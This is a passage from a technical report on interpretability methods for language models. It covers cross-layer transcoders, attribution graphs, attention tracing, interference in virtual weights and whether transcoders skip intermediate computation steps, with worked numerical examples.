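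A cross-layer transcoder merges the copies in either case. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the original MLP output there, Ameisen and colleagues compute

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

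JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The prediction for layer 9 thus combines the active features of layers 1 to 9. One loss trains all the layers together:

$$L = \sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\|w_i^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

Here $w_i^\ell$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants chosen by the experimenter. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature incurs about the same penalty whether it writes to one layer or to ten. Ten separate features, one per layer, would incur about ten times that penalty. The penalty therefore favours the merged description even when the layers act one after another, which can leave out steps that the model takes.

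### Replacing the MLP layers

The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of all MLP outputs. Its attention layers work as usual, but its features read a stream altered by earlier predictions, so errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model with a transcoder of 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so that very predictable tokens did not inflate the figure. This agreement is impressive for a model with every MLP layer replaced, but the replacement still often behaves differently from the original.

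To study one prompt, researchers build a local replacement model that removes this disagreement. At every layer and position, they add back the error $y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$ as a constant, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original model. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but it would match with an untrained transcoder too, since the error terms make up whatever is missing. The match also applies only to that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, because the errors would be different on another prompt.

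### From a virtual weight to an edge

An attribution graph displays the computation in the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features at each position, the token embeddings, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}(d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_\ell\,e_t$$

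Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_\ell$ sums over all routes from layer $\ell$ to the target that don't pass through another feature. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and an attention weight. The only other factors in $J_\ell$ are the frozen normalisation factors.

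Take a stream with two dimensions and a source feature in layer 1 with an activation of 3. Its decoder vectors for layers 1, 2 and 3 are $(0.2, 0)$, $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0, 0.3)$. The target is a feature in layer 4 at the same position, with encoder vector $(1, 0.5)$. If no head carries the signal and normalisation has no effect, $J_\ell$ is the identity and

$$w_{s\to t} = (0.3,\,0.4)\cdot(1,\,0.5) = 0.5, \qquad A_{s\to t} = 3\times0.5 = 1.5$$

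Single-layer transcoders might have needed three features to describe these three outputs. Suppose the source adds 1.5 to the target's input, the target's other inputs add up to −0.4, and its threshold is 1. The total input is 1.1, which is above the threshold, so the target's activation is 1.1. Without the source, the input would be −0.4 and the target would switch off. The edge gives the exact change in the target's input, 1.5, but the target's activation falls by only 1.1.

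Now put the target at a later token. A head in layer 3 attends from there to the source's position with weight 0.5, and its OV matrix doubles every vector. Attention runs before the MLP within each layer, so the head picks up what the source wrote for layers 1 and 2 but not for layer 3:

$$w_{s\to t} = 0.5\times2\,(0.3,\,0.1)\cdot(1,\,0.5) = 0.35, \qquad A_{s\to t} = 3\times0.35 = 1.05$$

If the head attended to the source with a weight of only 0.1 on another prompt, the same activation would give an edge of 0.21. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ between two positions therefore depends on the prompt. Only the direct connection at a single position has a virtual weight that is the same for every text, and even a large virtual weight may connect two features that are never active together.

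A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent. One of their graphs shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote that word's first letter, and these activate a feature that promotes "DAG".

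### How much of a graph is error?

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one stops without an explanation. Two scores measure how often this happens. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of the influence from token embeddings to the target logit that flows only through nodes that are not errors.

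To compute the influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to one. If $\mathcal A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along all paths of any length is

$$\mathcal B = \mathcal A+\mathcal A^2+\mathcal A^3+\cdots = (I-\mathcal A)^{-1}-I$$

On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Transcoders trained on each layer separately, with the same total number of features, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

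The two methods explain almost the same share of each node's input, but their replacement scores are far apart. Path length can account for most of this gap. If every node gets a share $c$ of its input from non-error nodes, a path of $n$ edges retains $c^n$ of its influence. On another prompt, average path length was 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the single-layer ones, which would give $0.80^{2.3}\approx0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$, close to the reported scores. This calculation is rough because the lengths and the scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that the cross-layer transcoder scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter. The score does not depend on whether the model's own computation is equally short.

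The replacement score also rises when more features are active. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, one of four methods had the worst reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score, because it used 452 features per token while the others used at most 360. The method with the highest scores reached 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, averaged over 100 prompts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that keeping all the original neurons gives a replacement score of 1.0 but explains nothing. It also found that one family of transcoders scored higher than a small set of active neurons, but another did not.

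Researchers can now train cross-layer transcoders outside Anthropic, which developed them. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained them for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The GPT-2 transcoder had 24,576 features per layer and an average of 10 active features per token, while the Llama transcoder had 65,536 and 22.5. Both explained about 75 percent of the variance of the MLP outputs. The graphs had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, which are higher than the scores for the 18-layer model, although these transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs less accurately. Ranking transcoders by scores from different models and prompts is therefore unsafe.

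Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder needs a decoder vector for every layer it can write to, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the model's depth. Draye and colleagues' formula gives about 18 billion parameters for the Llama transcoder, whereas the Llama model has roughly one billion. The transcoder took about 17.5 hours to train on eight H100 processors.

### Perturbing the original model

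The completeness and replacement scores come from the graph alone, so they do not show whether the original model takes the same steps. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's output in the original model and check whether other features respond as the graph predicts. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened a group of features that promote "DA", as expected.

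Such a result supports some parts of a graph more than others. Suppose the graph contains a chain from feature A to B to C. If the experimenter holds attention patterns fixed and changes A's output, the change in B's input follows almost automatically from the formula for the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they get this effect "for free". Checking whether C then changes as predicted is more informative, because that depends on how the original MLP layers respond.

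They also removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The influence predicted from the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs identify features that affect one another, although the correlation includes direct effects as well as effects through longer chains.

In a harder test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in the models' whole state. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The agreement became much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes, and they suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly responsible. The largest transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately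 than smaller ones but did slightly worse on this test of mechanistic faithfulness.

The tests in the case studies are less demanding. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related features together, often by more than was needed to remove them, and chose the range of layers with the greatest effect. These experiments can confirm that one group of features promotes another, but they hardly test the size of any single edge.

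### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph includes V-composition, because a route may run through several heads in a row. But each edge sums all its routes, so the graph does not show which heads carried the signal. These routes, like the paths through GPT-2 small, soon become too numerous to check one by one.

Q- and K-composition do not appear in the graph, because they work by changing attention patterns, which the graph treats as constants. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has strong edges from features at the first "Sally" to the output. These edges are correct, but they do not explain why the model attended to "Sally". In an induction circuit, a previous-token head helps by changing the key at "Sally", and the graph has no edge for this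 effect. The perturbation experiments cannot reveal it either, because they also hold attention patterns fixed. Path patching can reveal it, because it recomputes the attention after changing a key or query.

For some prompts, this omission removes nearly everything of interest. For example, when asked which year the Second World War ended and given three options, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer back to the letter "B" beside the correct year, but it doesn't show how the model picked that year.

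### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to attention scores. They write the stream at each position as a sum of features found by a sparse autoencoder, $x_i=\sum_m a_m(i)f_m+r_i$, where $f_m$ is a feature's direction and $r_i$ contains the bias and the reconstruction error. Substituting this into the attention logit gives

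$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\ell_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_m(i)\,a_n(j)\;f_m^\top W_{QK}f_n \;+\; \text{terms containing } r_i \text{ or } r_j$$

Each term in the sum is the amount by which one query-side feature and one key-side feature together raise or lower the logit. With a hundred active features at each position, one head has 10,000 terms for a single pair of tokens. Other methods look for simpler descriptions of the same interactions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns the interactions into readable rules, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for low-dimensional subspaces in which queries and keys match.

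Researchers also need to know which heads matter for an edge. To avoid sorting through so many routes, Kamath and colleagues train an autoencoder on the stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. A signal can then pass through at most one head per edge. Head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(f_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}f_s\big)\,A^{h}_{ij}$$

where $s$ is the source feature at position $j$ and $t$ the target feature at position $i$. The disadvantage is that signals now cross the original MLP layers, so those parts of the graph are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

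In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carry "Sally" to the output respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features only from the keys of these heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This directly tests a K-composition claim, though it required changing between 3 and 10 percent of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many changes were enough, probably because other heads normally compensate.

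In another example, the identity of the head is as important as the features it connects. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers depend on features at "banana", but different heads carry the information. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and the other does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' queries alone changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

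Explaining one attention score is not enough to explain the attention pattern, because the softmax compares scores across positions. A head may attend to one token because the others scored low. Kamath and colleagues compute the scores at all positions, but they have no automatic way to find the important low ones. Error terms can also interrupt the explanation. In the multiple-choice example, the heads detect a "correct answer" feature at the right option, but error terms leave unexplained how the model computed that feature.

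*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains the model to use as few connections between tokens as possible while keeping its loss close to the original. GPT-2 kept only 0.22 percent of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger model, kept 0.44 percent, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29.

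Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on both the sparse and the ordinary GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. The sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions to account for 90 percent of an edge. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 percent of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. With so few heads, they could trace the features behind each query and key, and they found that the keys depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large".

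The small change in loss shows that the retrained model predicts text about as well as the original. It may still use different circuits, since retraining may have moved a signal from one head to another. A circuit found in the sparse model is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and testing it requires patching the same connections in the original.

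## Why can a large virtual weight have no function?

The virtual weight between two transcoder features at the same token position does not depend on the text, so a map of these weights could in principle describe the model on all prompts at once, which an attribution graph cannot do. Superposition makes this difficult, because packing many features into few dimensions creates connections with no function, some of them large, alongside the useful ones.

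### Five features in two dimensions

Take the pentagon from the superposition example. Five early features, A to E, write along unit vectors 72 degrees apart in a two-dimensional stream. A later layer has five features, A′ to E′, and each should respond only to the early feature with the same letter. Each reads along that feature's direction with its own gain, which is 0.5 for A′ and 3 for C′. The virtual weight is the gain times the cosine between the two directions:

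| Later feature | From A | From B | From C | From D | From E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.15 |
| C′ | −2.43 | 0.93 | 3.00 | 0.93 | −2.43 |

The model needs only the connections from A to A′ and from C to C′. But the connection from B to C′ is nearly twice as strong as the one from A to A′, and the connection from A to C′ is nearly five times as strong. No size cut-off can therefore keep both useful connections and remove the others.

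Better directions would not solve the problem. The 25 virtual weights form a 5 × 5 matrix that is the product of a 5 × 2 matrix and a 2 × 5 matrix, so its rank is at most 2. The required matrix has five nonzero entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is 5.

The model can still work well. Suppose A′ stays off when its input is below 0.2, and C′ when its input is below 1. If only one early feature is active at a time, with strength 1, both later features respond correctly and the eight unwanted weights have no effect. But if B and D are active together, C′ receives 1.85 and switches on even though C is absent. So the weight from B to C′ can have no effect on one text and contribute to an error on another, and we cannot tell from the weight which texts the model will be given.

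Large models have so many pairs of features that some strong connections would arise by chance. If a million features write to a stream of 768 dimensions and a million others read from it, there are a trillion pairs. If the features' directions were random, the cosine between a typical pair would be about 0.036, but the largest would be about 0.25.

### When is an overlap interference?

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) introduced the name weight superposition for this effect. Suppose a weight matrix joins two layers whose features are both in superposition. Let $U^X_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ in the first layer and $U^Y_j$ the direction of feature $j$ in the second. The connection from $i$ to $j$ and the connection from $k$ to $l$ then interfere by

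$$(U^X_i\cdot U^X_k)\,(U^Y_j\cdot U^Y_l)$$

Two connections therefore interfere only if both their sources and their targets overlap. The same note suggested that interference between weights can sometimes help, while interference between features always seems harmful. The second claim now looks too pessimistic, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, their overlap can strengthen the signal. If B nearly always accompanied C in our example, the weight from B to C′ would carry additional evidence to C′ that C was present.

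An overlap is therefore not enough to call a weight interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider two definitions in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The first counts as interference any difference between the model's weights and the ideal weights it would have if features did not have to share dimensions. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it alone leaves the model's loss the same or lower. This report uses the second definition because nobody knows the ideal weights of a real language model.

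Olah and colleagues trained a toy model to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, then trained it again from a different random starting point. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. They then trained a model with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of useful connections. In that model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, as they do in our table. They describe these results as very preliminary.

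### Correcting weights by co-activation

If two features are never active together, a positive weight between them probably does nothing. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight $V_{ij}$, from source $i$ to target $j$, by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. They use two versions, called expected residual attribution (ERA) and target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

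$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}, \qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb E[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

$a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations, and the expectations are averages over a large collection of text. ERA is the average amount the source contributes directly while the target is active. TWERA gives more weight to the tokens on which the target is strongly active. Suppose a weight of 0.9 joins two features that are never active together, and a weight of 0.05 joins a target to a source that always has activation 10 when the target is active. With TWERA, the first weight becomes 0 and the second becomes 0.5.

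Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights of a feature in their 18-layer research model that promotes the names of games. Many of the largest weights led to features with no clear relation to games. When they sorted the connections by TWERA instead, many more of the top ones made sense. They also sampled 1,000 features and recorded their connections over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in the sample. This is good evidence that large weights can have no function, but it doesn't rule out rare uses. A pair of features that is active together once in 50 million tokens on average would have about a 5 percent chance of never being active together in a sample of that size.

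Researchers at Anthropic also studied global weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues avoided most interference by keeping only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the remaining virtual weights were interpretable. Features for particular operands connect to features that act like entries in an addition table, and these connect to features for the sum. In work on refusals, the researchers followed TWERA connections backwards from a general "harmful request" feature to features for specific kinds of harm, and forwards to features that promote a refusal. Attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts supported this, because several dozen features that were consistently influential in refusals also had strong global connections to one another. The graphs are stronger evidence here than the sensible labels, since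 they come from prompts that the model refused.

The corrections also have weaknesses. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights get high TWERA scores, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that this makes the result depend on the dataset. Both corrections also set a working inhibitory connection to zero if its strong negative weight keeps the target switched off, because the two features are then never active together. Neither correction measures whether a change in the target reaches the model's output.

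### A transformer small enough to measure

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the effect on the output directly. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They also trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP layer. The model has no layer normalisation, so every path between two nonlinear steps is a fixed product of matrices. Multiplying these matrices out gives six families of virtual weights:

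| Source and target | Route | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | Direct | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit | Through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature | Through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to input | Attention score in one of four heads | 104.9 million |

An input here is one of the 4,096 tokens or one of the 1,024 positions. The expanded model has about 331 million weights, over a hundred times as many as the original. When the transcoder's error is added back, the expanded model reproduces the original's output exactly.

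Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight $w$ two scores. Effectiveness estimates how far the output probabilities would move without the weight:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[a^\top F a\big], \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$$

The vector $a$ contains the weight's contribution to each logit, $p$ contains the output probabilities, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. The score approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight that affects only logit $j$, with source activation $s$, it simplifies to

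$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb E\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

A large weight can have almost no effect if its target is never a plausible next token. Suppose the source token makes up one in a thousand tokens of the text. A weight of 3 to a target with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about $4.5\times10^{-7}$. A weight of 2 to a target with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of $3.2\times10^{-4}$, about 700 times as much.

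For a weight that leads to a feature, the researchers remove the weight and recompute the feature's activation, applying the feature's threshold. The score therefore counts inhibition that switches a feature off, which ERA and TWERA miss.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. For a weight to logit $j$, with $t$ the correct next token,

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb E\Big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf 1_{j=t}\Big]$$

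A positive score means the weight helps. The first term is the harm a positive weight does by taking probability from all other tokens, and the second is the benefit of raising the correct logit.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The training data include titles in capital letters, and the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", with "E". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. The second term of the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero, and the first is negative whenever "IN" occurs, so the weight can only make predictions on the training set worse.

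The damage is small because other paths lower the logit of "utions". In the numerical example, if the token with probability 0.0001 were never correct, removing the weight of 3 would lower the loss by only 0.0001 nats each time the source token occurred. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to remove such a weight, especially if doing so would disturb useful weights that share its dimensions.

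Turner and colleagues found that the "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective connections from "IN" lead to plausible continuations in capital letters, with "T" first and "E" second. Because the "utions" weight joins an input token to an output token, this example does not depend on the transcoder, and a badly chosen feature cannot explain it.

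### Size is a poor guide

Across all the weights from "IN" to the logits, size is only weakly related to helpfulness. The sizes also vary much less than the effects. The median weight is about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum.

Large weights can be helpful or misleading. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights helpfully raise the probability of bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

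A third feature shows how two large inputs can cancel. It activates on line breaks in code, but its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs add up to a nearly constant amount. The attention layer detects that the text is the right kind of code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep the feature off at those tokens, so it activates mainly at line breaks. The largest positive weights do change the feature's input, but someone who read only those weights could wrongly conclude that the feature responds to a token's position in the text.

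Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families over a billion tokens. The most effective weights were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times higher than any harmful weight in the sample. In the middle range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness there shows that a connection has an effect but not whether that effect is helpful.

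### How much can be removed?

If most virtual weights are interference, we should be able to delete them and read the circuits from what remains. Turner and colleagues removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70 percent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the trained model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of a uniform guess. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more.

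The remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million weights, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. When the researchers kept only 1 percent, roughly the original number of parameters, the model became much worse.

A better score would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness, although many of these averages were too close to zero to matter. About 40 percent were negative, so the sign alone is weak evidence about a typical weight. Tens of percent of the weights still helped by an amount whose confidence interval excluded zero. But about 2.4 percent of all weights would account for 90 percent of the total measured benefit, and 13.6 percent for 99 percent. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

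Turner and colleagues conclude that the description needs to change. For example, one rule connecting groups of tokens, such as the words of one language, might replace thousands of connections between individual tokens. This is plausible but untested. They also acknowledge that some of their transcoder's features still respond to several unrelated things. The model was still improving when training stopped, so a fully trained one might have a different amount of interference.

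### Training the unwanted connections away

Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders try to prevent the problem during training. Each virtual weight gets a mask $M_{st}$ that is either 0 or 1, and a feature receives only the connections that remain. Leaving out attention and normalisation, the activation of target $t$ is

$$\tilde a_t = \phi\Big(\sum_s M_{st}V_{st}\,\tilde a_s\Big)$$

where $\phi$ is the transcoder's activation function. Training penalises each connection that is kept, while still requiring the features to reproduce the original model's activations. Two features are then either connected on every text or on none. Unlike the co-activation corrections, the mask can keep a useful negative weight.

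In an early trial on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, reconstruction improved when features kept more connections, and many of the features and connections made sense. But the features researchers examined typically had around a hundred connections each, and reconstruction remained poor. Many features also stopped activating during training, as they did in ordinary transcoders trained for comparison, so the trial provides little evidence about whether sparse connections can work. The method also takes attention patterns from the original model, so it doesn't explain Q- or K-composition.

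A mask that keeps few connections can also produce a new model that reaches the same output by different steps. Turner and colleagues point to a similar problem with transformers trained to have mostly zero weights. A replication of that work found the resulting circuits were small and readable but could be unfaithful to the model's computation.

### Finding evidence of use

A virtual weight can suggest where to look for communication between two features, but evidence that the model uses the connection has to come from real text. If the weight is positive, an experimenter needs texts on which both features are active. If it is negative, the experimenter needs texts on which the target feature would be active without the inhibition. Path patching between the two features can then show whether the target feature and the model's output depend on the connection.

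Low average effectiveness over a large corpus is not enough to dismiss a connection, because a weight that is essential on one token in ten million can score lower than one that slightly changes common predictions. A large effect from removing a single connection also doesn't show what that connection does. In the line-break example, removing only one of the two position inputs would disturb the balance between them and make position seem more important than it is. Removing both would show how little they contribute together.

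The one-layer experiment also doesn't show how interference affects a chain of layers, because its transcoder features connect to inputs and logits but not to one another. In a deeper model, a feature that interference switches on by mistake sends its output to every later layer. If C′ wrongly activates at 1.85, the features that read from it receive the same signal as if C had been present. Their thresholds might block the error, or several small errors might add up and activate more features. Measuring these effects requires a model with at least two layers of features.

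## Can a cross-layer transcoder leave out steps that the model takes?

A cross-layer transcoder merges repeated copies of a feature by letting one early feature write to many later layers. An early feature can therefore also supply the result of a computation that the model carries out much later. If features in layer 1 can predict layer 9's output, the transcoder needs no features for the steps in between, and its attribution graph has a direct edge where the model has a chain of steps. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) built a small network in which this happens and looked for signs of it in language models.

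### Building a feature together or in steps

In cross-layer superposition, layers 5 and 6 each compute part of the same feature. Layer 6 would add its part even if layer 5 had added nothing, so a single transcoder feature that writes to both layers describes them correctly. In a multi-step computation, layer 6 reads an intermediate result from layer 5 and turns it into something else. A single transcoder feature could still reproduce both outputs, but it would leave out layer 6's dependence on layer 5.

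Lange and colleagues propose to tell the cases apart by comparing the directions in which the layers write. If layer 5 writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to the feature that layer 6 outputs, they take this as unambiguous evidence of a multi-step computation.

We think this is too strong. Layers 5 and 6 could write $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in response to the same earlier signal, and a later component could read along $(1,1)$. The two outputs are perpendicular, yet neither layer depends on the other. Features can also rotate. When Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues learned features for all layers of a model at once, some changed direction from layer to layer without becoming weaker. The diagnostic can also fail the other way. A layer that amplifies a feature from the layer before writes in the same direction as that layer, although it depends on it completely. And in a crowded stream, an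 intermediate result may overlap with the final one only because there is too little room.

It is more reliable to intervene by removing layer 5's output only from layer 6's input and checking whether layer 6 still makes its contribution. This is path patching between two MLP layers, which Lange and colleagues also recommend as the cleanest causal test. If the contribution disappears, layer 6 depends on layer 5, and the directions then help to show whether layer 6 transforms the signal or only amplifies it.

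The spread of a learned feature's decoder vectors across layers can't replace this test. *fmxcoders* (2026) examined crosscoders, which learn one set of features from the activations of several layers. The features' decoder norms were spread evenly across layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively drove each feature's activation.

### A network with two steps

The network of Lange and colleagues computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. It has two MLP layers with residual connections. The first has four neurons, which detect differences within each pair of inputs:

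$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which checks that both pairs differ:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Each of the nine quantities has its own subspace in the stream, so there is no superposition. The whole expression is true for the example input $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$ and $d=1$.

| Neuron | Input to the ReLU | Output |
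|---|---|---|
| e | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| f | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| g | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| h | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| i | 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |

If we change $d$ to −1, then $h$ falls to 0, the input to the last neuron is $1-1=0$, and the output is 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four features correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true, and write the outputs of both layers directly. The other four each detect one way in which an XOR can be false, and cancel what the first four would otherwise add. One feature is active when the expression is true, and two or three are active when it is false.

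We can write down a shortcut of this kind by hand. For the input in the table, use the feature

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$

On that input the feature equals $4-3=1$. On each of the other fifteen, the sum of the four signed inputs is at most 2, so the feature is 0. Four such features, one for each input on which $i$ is true, compute $i$ from the original inputs in one step.

The shortcut makes the transcoder mispredict the effect of an intervention. If we remove $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from the stream before the second layer reads it, the last neuron receives −1 and outputs 0. The transcoder still predicts 1, because all its active features read the stream before the first layer. Lange and colleagues confirmed that cutting this connection breaks the original network.

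They also trained a separate transcoder for each layer. The second layer's transcoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and its feature was active only when the expression was true, as in the original. Training could have failed here too, because the inputs $a$ to $d$ are still in the stream at the second layer and a transcoder could have looked up the answer from them.

### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

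Some first-layer features must be active anyway to reconstruct the first layer. The usual penalty increases little when such a feature writes to more layers, partly because it joins the feature's decoder vectors $d^{\,\ell}$ before taking the norm. If each of $N$ decoder vectors has length 1, the joint norm is $\sqrt N$, whereas the norms of $N$ separate features would add up to $N$. The tanh makes this difference larger. Suppose the penalty for a feature writing to one layer is $\tanh(1)=0.76$. Writing to a second layer raises it by only 0.13, to $\tanh(\sqrt2)=0.89$. A separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.76, six times as much. Transcoders that keep a fixed number of active features don't penalize the second decoder vector at all.

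A shallow network usually needs many more neurons than a deep one to compute the same function, which ought to discourage shortcuts. But the penalty applies only to features that are active on a given token. The four lookup features above replace one neuron, and only one of the four is active at a time. The size of the dictionary does limit this kind of lookup. An AND of ten XORs has 1,024 true inputs, so a transcoder would need 1,024 lookup features to replace the single neuron in the second layer. Lange and colleagues accept that such lookup tables may be infeasible in larger problems, which would make a transcoder more likely to learn the real intermediate steps.

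In their experiments, the second-layer features disappeared once the penalty was strong enough and there were enough features, which supports this explanation. However, the toy network gives little evidence of how much the shortcut increases sparsity. Both kinds of transcoder they analysed had about two active features per input, while an average of 1.25 of the network's own five neurons are active at a time. The feature and neuron counts aren't strictly comparable, because the transcoders learned to predict standardised activations, in which an inactive neuron no longer has the value zero.

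### Signs of skipped steps in language models

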